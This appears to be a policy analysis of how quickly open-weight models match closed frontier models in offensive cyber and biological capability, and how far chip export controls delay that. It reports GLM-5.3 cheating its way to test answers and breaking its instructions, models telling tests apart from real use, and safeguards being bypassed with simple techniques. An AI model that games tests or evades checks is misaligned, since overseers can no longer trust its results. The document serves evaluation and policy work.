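The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' list prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on a range cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition doesn't help much with a step that a model can't do at all.

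AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The ranges were easier than a well-defended network, since they had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that it could not predict from the study whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

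### After the jump of April 2026

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders.

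By June, some observers thought it was already too late for such restrictions. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were right to tell organisations to prepare. The advice was sensible, but American tests suggest that open-weight models were still well short of Mythos Preview.

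The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking overall as Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model trailed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. The test uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and awards points for each stage a model reaches on the way to full control. GLM-5.2 got 21 per cent of the points, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent.

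The gap to the newest models was even wider when the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached between 28 and 29. The institutes called these results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted allowed them to run only some of their tests.

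A wide gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a long lag, because CAISI and AISI were comparing K3 with the best models of July, which had improved very quickly since February. The lag on The Last Ones depends heavily on how it is measured. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts, so the lag by first success was about three months. But by then the best closed models were completing it six or seven times out of ten. An attacker who can try many small companies may be content with one success in ten, but someone who wants to break into a particular company has more use for a reliable model, because a failed attempt may alert the target.

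Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the April frontier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company launched it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety controls. In Z.ai's own tests, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on ExploitBench. Fasano and colleagues concluded at the end of September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in open-weight form, after about five months. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

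Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in describing Z.ai's free model, GLM-5.3, as dangerous. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, rated the model slightly lower than Anthropic did. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combines results from several tests into a single score. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

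Epoch AI's title gives a lag of six to seven months, measured to mid-October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. AISI measures the time from one release to the next. If Epoch AI had measured to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, its figure would have been roughly four and a half to five and a half months. The two organisations' estimates are therefore closer than their headline figures.

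Some of GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its abilities. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests it broke its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it got some answers that way. A real attacker wouldn't mind a model that ignores rules, but a model that takes a shortcut to an answer hasn't necessarily shown the skill being tested.

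### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier of June

In December, AISI reported that an open-weight model had matched a closed model released after the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, all with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but didn't need to change K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks.

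*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the two models' attacks on simulated networks. In one test, the model starts inside the network of a small company with antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro completed this version once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, though their average results were similar.

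Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. The range's builders had not deliberately included a way to break in, and a security review had found none. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, so the leading closed models had moved ahead again.

Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, from Mythos 5's release to K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone who wanted to run the model privately waited nearly five months. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. So far, then, the April jump has taken about as long to reach open-weight models as the smaller improvements before it.

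A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, the total cost per success, including failures, was about $140 on the first range and $420 on the harder one. Each model had only ten attempts on each of these ranges, so K3.1 Pro could easily be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5. AISI also didn't test exploit development, where K3 had been weakest. The networks again had no defenders and no response to alarms, and all except Zero Energy had a planted route for the attack.

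### A test on a real browser

GLM-5.3 has also succeeded against software that people use. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested it for Epoch AI on security fixes that browser developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In an offline test, without human help, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model could change that.

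Attacks of this kind, which used to require a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model, now require a model that anyone can download and a sum that many criminals could afford. The test doesn't give another estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI didn't establish when a closed model could first have done the same. But it is a good reason not to dismiss the results on cyber ranges as artificial, since nobody had planted weaknesses in Firefox for the model to find. Epoch AI expects such attacks to increase as open-weight models improve.

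### Cyber compared with general ability

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Raschka found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Raschka's figure for 3 December is longer, at 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared by then. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index.

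K3.1 Pro thus matched a model from early September in general ability but one from June in hacking. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Raschka looked for the first closed model with an equal score, whereas AISI compared K3.1 Pro with a model from June, and K3.1 Pro might also have equalled a somewhat later one. General tests can also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, but it adds that some private testers ran the models through hosting companies that may have made them perform worse.

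| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, as of October |
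| Faisal, on AISI's new ranges | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Each of these lags starts at the closed model's release. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the capability stayed restricted for longer than the table shows.

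### How much of the lag comes from chip controls?

The leading open-weight models in these tests came from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all Chinese companies subject to American chip controls. Their lag gives only an upper limit on the delay that the controls cause. If a capability appears in an American model and then in a Chinese open-weight model five months later, the controls can't have delayed the Chinese model by more than five months, unless the Chinese company would otherwise have developed the capability first.

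Export controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can buy, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out on 1 December, almost three times as far as K3.1 Pro had been. So a developer can trail by half a year without any chip controls. The companies with the best models mostly keep their weights private, which means the lag depends partly on how good the models are at the companies willing to publish weights.

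Copying could make the lag shorter than the Chinese companies' own resources would allow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Fable's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and very little about exploits. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that copying took place, because K3 would have had the same weakness if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking. If Kratsios is right, chip controls may have held back Moonshot's own research by more than the lag suggests, because copying made up some of the difference.

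Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, K3's lag reflects controls that did not fully keep restricted chips from Moonshot. Chinese companies could also legally rent such chips abroad until 19 November 2026, two weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. All the lags in the table therefore date from before the controls extended to rented chips.

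Developers also decide how good at hacking to make their models and when to publish them. Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise. Moonshot, by contrast, said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The lag might have been shorter without Moonshot's decision, and a chip shortage would not explain that difference.

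Measured capability also depends on how many tokens testers let a model use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human would need. That length had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. Giving GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the whole open-weight lag. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to use more of them could do better with an open-weight model than the lag implies.

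### What GLM-5.3's further training shows

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported the same explanation from the company. Z.ai says GLM-5.3, launched two months after GLM-5.2, scored more than twice as high on tests of exploitation. The company was surprised by how quickly this ability developed as it scaled up post-training. Even if Axios is right that Z.ai had trained the model on such tasks, the company could still have underestimated the result.

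Chip controls could therefore hold back a developer's next big pre-training run without stopping its existing model from becoming much better at hacking. But post-training can also take a lot of chips, because the model may need a huge number of attempts at practice tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 trained further with "substantially larger post-training compute". Tighter chip controls might well have slowed that work.

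Chip controls would do less against someone who starts with a published model. Once the weights of K3 or GLM-5.2 are available, anyone with enough skill can train them further without paying for the pre-training. A government could probably reproduce what Z.ai did, but few criminal groups could, since they would need good practice tasks and experienced engineers as well as chips.

### Setting the lags beside the delay formula

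If a lag of t years came entirely from a shortage of compute, the delay formula can be run backwards, from the yearly fall in the requirement (g) to the original gap between the compute needed (C) and the developer's own (B):

C/B = gᵗ

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Gap implied by a 4-month lag | Gap implied by a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 10× | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
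| 60× | 3.9-fold | 11-fold |

If compute requirements fall at the central rate of 10× a year, the cyber lags are consistent with developers having between a quarter and a half of the compute the capability required when it first appeared. If their compute was also growing 2.5× a year, they could have started with less, between about a seventh and a third.

The real difference in resources seems to be larger. Anthropic's more than tenfold lead in compute spending over Z.ai and MiniMax should take at least a year to close if the compute needed falls 10× a year. A lag of, say, five and a half months could be explained if distillation cut the compute needed by a further 3.5×, or if the compute needed for hacking skills fell about 150× a year, which is very fast but can't be ruled out. The Chinese companies may also have put a larger share of their compute into the models they released, or had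 more chips than their reported spending suggests. We can't tell from the lags which of these happened.

The formula also describes these models' development poorly, because it assumes that a developer trains a model from scratch as soon as it has enough compute. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro started from existing models, so the relevant C covers only the extra training. The lags are measured between release dates, which depend on safety tests and commercial plans as well as on when training finished. The frontier also moves in jumps, so an open-weight model that falls just short of an April model may have to count as the equal of a March one. With so few models, one release can change the estimate by months.

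For the same reason, the fall in the lag from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026 is weak evidence that the controls are losing their effect. A narrower gap in compute could explain it, but so could more copying or a decision by Z.ai to put more work into coding and hacking.

AISI expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier of December 2026 during 2027. Zero Energy is a convenient marker for this because GPT-6 Astra can compromise it and K3.1 Pro can't. If the controls on rented chips work, Chinese developers might take noticeably longer than seven months to produce an open-weight model that can compromise Zero Energy. But Moonshot has already deliberately made one model worse at hacking, and if other developers do the same, the lag could grow for reasons unrelated to chips.

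## Do biological capabilities spread in the same way?

Open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months, but no published study gives a comparable figure for biology. They probably gain biological knowledge about as fast as they gain other knowledge. But someone who wanted to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

Chip controls affect two relevant kinds of AI system very differently. General language models might help a novice do things that experts already know how to do. Biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. They are mostly useful to people who already know some biology, and might help them make something that doesn't exist yet.

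### How much compute design models need

AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, but the largest design models take thousands of times more. Hayes and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* that the largest version of ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter for each letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

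| Model | Training compute | Time on 100 H200s | Time on 750 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10²⁰ FLOP | Under an hour | A few minutes |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 months | 12 weeks |

The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies from roughly 750 H200s, so a customer just below the threshold could train a model like Evo 2 in about three months. A Chinese internet company with 10,000 H200s of its own could do it in a week. These times assume that the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed.

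President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to allow for this. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A hundred H200s can perform 10²³ operations in a month, so enforcing the lower threshold would have meant monitoring fairly small clusters. It would still have missed AlphaFold, which was trained with a thousandth of that compute.

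The training requirement hardly matters for Evo 2 itself, because the Arc Institute has published the weights. If it had kept them private, someone running 100 H200s for 100 days would have had about a sixth of the compute needed to train an equivalent. The delay formula gives a wait of about 1.7 years if the requirement fell 3× a year, or ten months if it fell 10×. But those rates come from language models and may be wrong for models of DNA.

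Design models have so far been hard for most people to use, which gives some protection that chip controls don't, but that protection is weakening. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that language-model agents can increasingly run some design work by themselves, so a wider range of people could use specialised models. Experts can also use agents to test and refine far more designs. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of models released up to October 2025, in which agents could find the genetic sequences they needed online but struggled to assemble a complete design. If a novice needs a capable agent to operate a design model, chip controls may delay the novice by delaying the agent, even though they barely affect the design model.

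### How much models help on a computer

Language models have overtaken experts on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent. Models first beat that score in 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60 per cent above it.

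A model that can answer a question correctly doesn't necessarily help a person who doesn't know what to ask. So researchers also run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In one, AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those with a model.

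*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader study with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy and worked through many questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each usually did one long programming task, either with or without models. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks.

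Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On four sets, the researchers also compared the novices with experts who had no models. The novices scored higher on three, including a virology test (28 per cent to 22) and a human pathogens test (41 to 31), while the experts scored higher on molecular biology (33 to 25). The comparison favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, which suggests that the novices sometimes overruled good advice or failed to ask for it.

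On the eighth set, a long virology design problem, models made no significant difference. Novices with models averaged 53 per cent, and those without averaged 58. All participants had received the key scientific paper, so a model could save them little searching, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The null result is therefore weak evidence that models can't help with long problems. It suggests that much of the benefit on the other sets came from finding information quickly, which is useful to someone planning an attack but not enough to carry one out.

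### What happened in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a harmless virus. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical help. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

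The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Among all participants, there was no significant difference on any individual task. The closest was growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was larger (80 per cent against 63 per cent) and statistically significant.

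In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely. People with models also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them least, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

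Too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with excellent forecasting records and 47 biosecurity and virology experts for predictions. Their forecasts were also too high, at 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the model group. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a twofold one.

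In some ways the laboratory was also easier than real life. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did each task separately rather than combining them into one project. Someone acting alone would have to obtain everything, probably without attracting attention, and better models can give only limited help with that.

### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

Many people took the trial as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't get from written instructions. On that view, better models would help novices only a little, because the hard part is doing the work by hand and judging the results by eye.

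Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to check this. Their analysis, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, focused on a task that included a computer-based step, choosing the right starting materials. The original records seemed to show that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

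But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, just 29 people began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice at a step where a text-based assistant should have been most useful, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

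The 41 per cent probably overestimates what the others would have achieved with good advice, since people who caught a model's mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Nobody has yet repeated the whole trial with 2026 models. But the reanalysis makes it hard to take reassurance about current models from the 2025 result, because some of the barrier in 2025 was bad advice, and models' advice has been improving quickly.

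In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without a model's help, which the organisers had expected to be hard. It also counts against their argument, because very few people completed the whole sequence even with eight weeks, free materials and a professional laboratory. Both results fit a barrier that stops most novices but not all, and whether that is good enough depends on how many people try.

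Some of the people who might try are trained scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) puts the number of cases at five. Trained scientists already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked, so a model's knowledge may help them more, which trials of novices can't measure. Anthropic could find these users only because their requests went through its servers.

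### Where developers have drawn the line

Developers have mostly added safeguards before anyone could show real-world uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) records that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 that May. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the decision, and that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

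By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which tested models more than a year older. To manage the risk, Anthropic now offers one model in two forms, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's checks.

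Progress at the frontier has not been uniformly fast. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model was highly capable in biology but showed mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump. The testers were more concerned that an early version, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. When a closed model's own refusals fail, its developer can add another filter, but that safeguard isn't available for a model with public weights.

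### What is known about open-weight models

CAISI put sensitive biological questions to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June 2026. It answered them much more often than the American models did, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent answer full of mistakes would have counted as compliance. A determined user can also remove the remaining refusals after downloading the weights.

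The best available evidence on ability is indirect. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 79 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for Mythos Preview. That gap is far smaller than the one on ExploitBench. But olympiad problems are a poor test of whether a model can give laboratory advice, and a model could easily do well on a general science test while being weak in virology.

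If biological capabilities spread in the same way as general ability, open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year. GPT-5.2 came out more than three months after the laboratory trial ended, so by mid-2026 anyone who could rent a server could probably run an open-weight model at least as knowledgeable as the models the participants had used. It is unknown whether the open-weight models of late 2026 have reached Anthropic's CB-1 level, but with a six-month lag they would roughly match the closed models of early summer.

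Safeguards on closed models may limit copying in biology, as they may have done in hacking, but in 2025 they were weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

Hacking requires knowledge of ordinary software, so a developer can't remove everything useful to an attacker from a model without ruining its ability to program. Much dangerous biological knowledge is more specialised. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could remove it from the training data without harming the model's other abilities.

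They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats, using a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a second model to review them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and about as well on other tests.

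The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards that developers add after training. Filtering is an advantage for open-weight models because a few hours of further training can often stop a model from refusing requests, but the model still can't provide information it never learned.

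But the protection has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a user with the right documents or an agent with a search engine might supply what was filtered out. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from general biology. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens is also a small job, taking about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H200 could perform in under nine hours. An attacker who wanted to train the model further would have more trouble finding suitable text than finding the chips.

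Filtering also depends on every developer doing it. One capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data is enough to make the knowledge available, and filtering does not remove knowledge from models whose weights are already public.

Makers of design models have used the same approach. The Arc Institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on virus data restored a limited amount of the missing ability. On one prediction test, the model did only slightly better than chance. Excluding data therefore seems to make misuse harder without preventing it, and most of the excluded data are in public databases.

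### Slow feedback, for developers and for governments

A computer can check within seconds whether a hacking attempt has worked, so a developer can let a model practise thousands of times. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking in two months through post-training alone. A biology experiment can take days or weeks, costs money each time and may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice. For the same amount of compute, models should therefore improve more slowly at practical biology than at hacking. This difference may not last, because GovAI expects that automated laboratories could eventually let models run experiments and learn from the results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research that already measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone.

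Slow feedback also makes it hard to notice when a model becomes dangerous. AISI can run a new model on a cyber range, but it would be unethical to have people make a real weapon as a test, so researchers use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results carry over. These substitutes are also slow. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out almost six months later, about as long as it takes an open-weight model to match a closed one. It took another nine months to find that bad advice explained part of the result.

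A more sensitive trial would have to be much bigger. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 500 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Written tests are faster, but the best models have outscored experts on many of them since 2024 or 2025, so another high score is weak evidence of what a novice could now do with a model's help. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected.

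For hacking, AISI knows when closed and open-weight models first completed The Last Ones, but there are no such dates for biology. Developers can say when they could no longer rule out a capability, but this may be well before or after a novice could use it. A government relying on chip controls to delay biological misuse would therefore not know when the delay had begun, and might learn that it had ended only after open-weight models had the capability.

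## What can chip controls still deny?

Chip controls may delay a hacking or biological capability by months or a few years, but they can't keep it from a well-resourced government for good. They might still limit, for much longer, the quality of a rival's best model compared with the leader's and how many copies of a model the rival can run, for how long and for how many users.

### Holding back a rival's best model

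In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that falling training costs don't reduce developers' demand for chips. A more intelligent model is worth so much that developers spend whatever they save, or more, on training a better one. He thinks many people mistakenly treat AI as one product of constant quality that keeps getting cheaper, and so expect that everybody will soon need fewer chips. The leader can also train a better model as costs fall, and it has a bigger budget than its rivals, so cheaper training alone doesn't let them catch up.

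Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 fitted this picture. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about 4× a year, so a developer should have been able to match the American models of a year earlier for a quarter to a third of their cost. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a gap worth about a factor of two in compute, so a training cost eight times lower would have been normal. The difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

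He didn't argue that controls could have denied China a model like V3. In his view, they weren't designed to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought well-enforced controls could keep that many out of China. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but $100 billion is hard to hide. Only the United States and its allies would then have such models, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one and prevent China from gaining military dominance.

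Much of this case depends on the last step. Brookings, a Washington think tank, discusses an argument that tight controls make sense if superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate quickly, while looser ones may be right if progress levels off. Amodei also now looks overconfident about smuggling. He suggested that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, but later estimates of the number smuggled come close to that.

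### How large the compute gap is

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large systems, put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent. China's share is smaller by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time. This estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented from foreign owners. It also excludes smuggled chips, which would raise the share to about 8 per cent at Epoch AI's median estimate.

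Epoch AI measures these stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing speed. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million.

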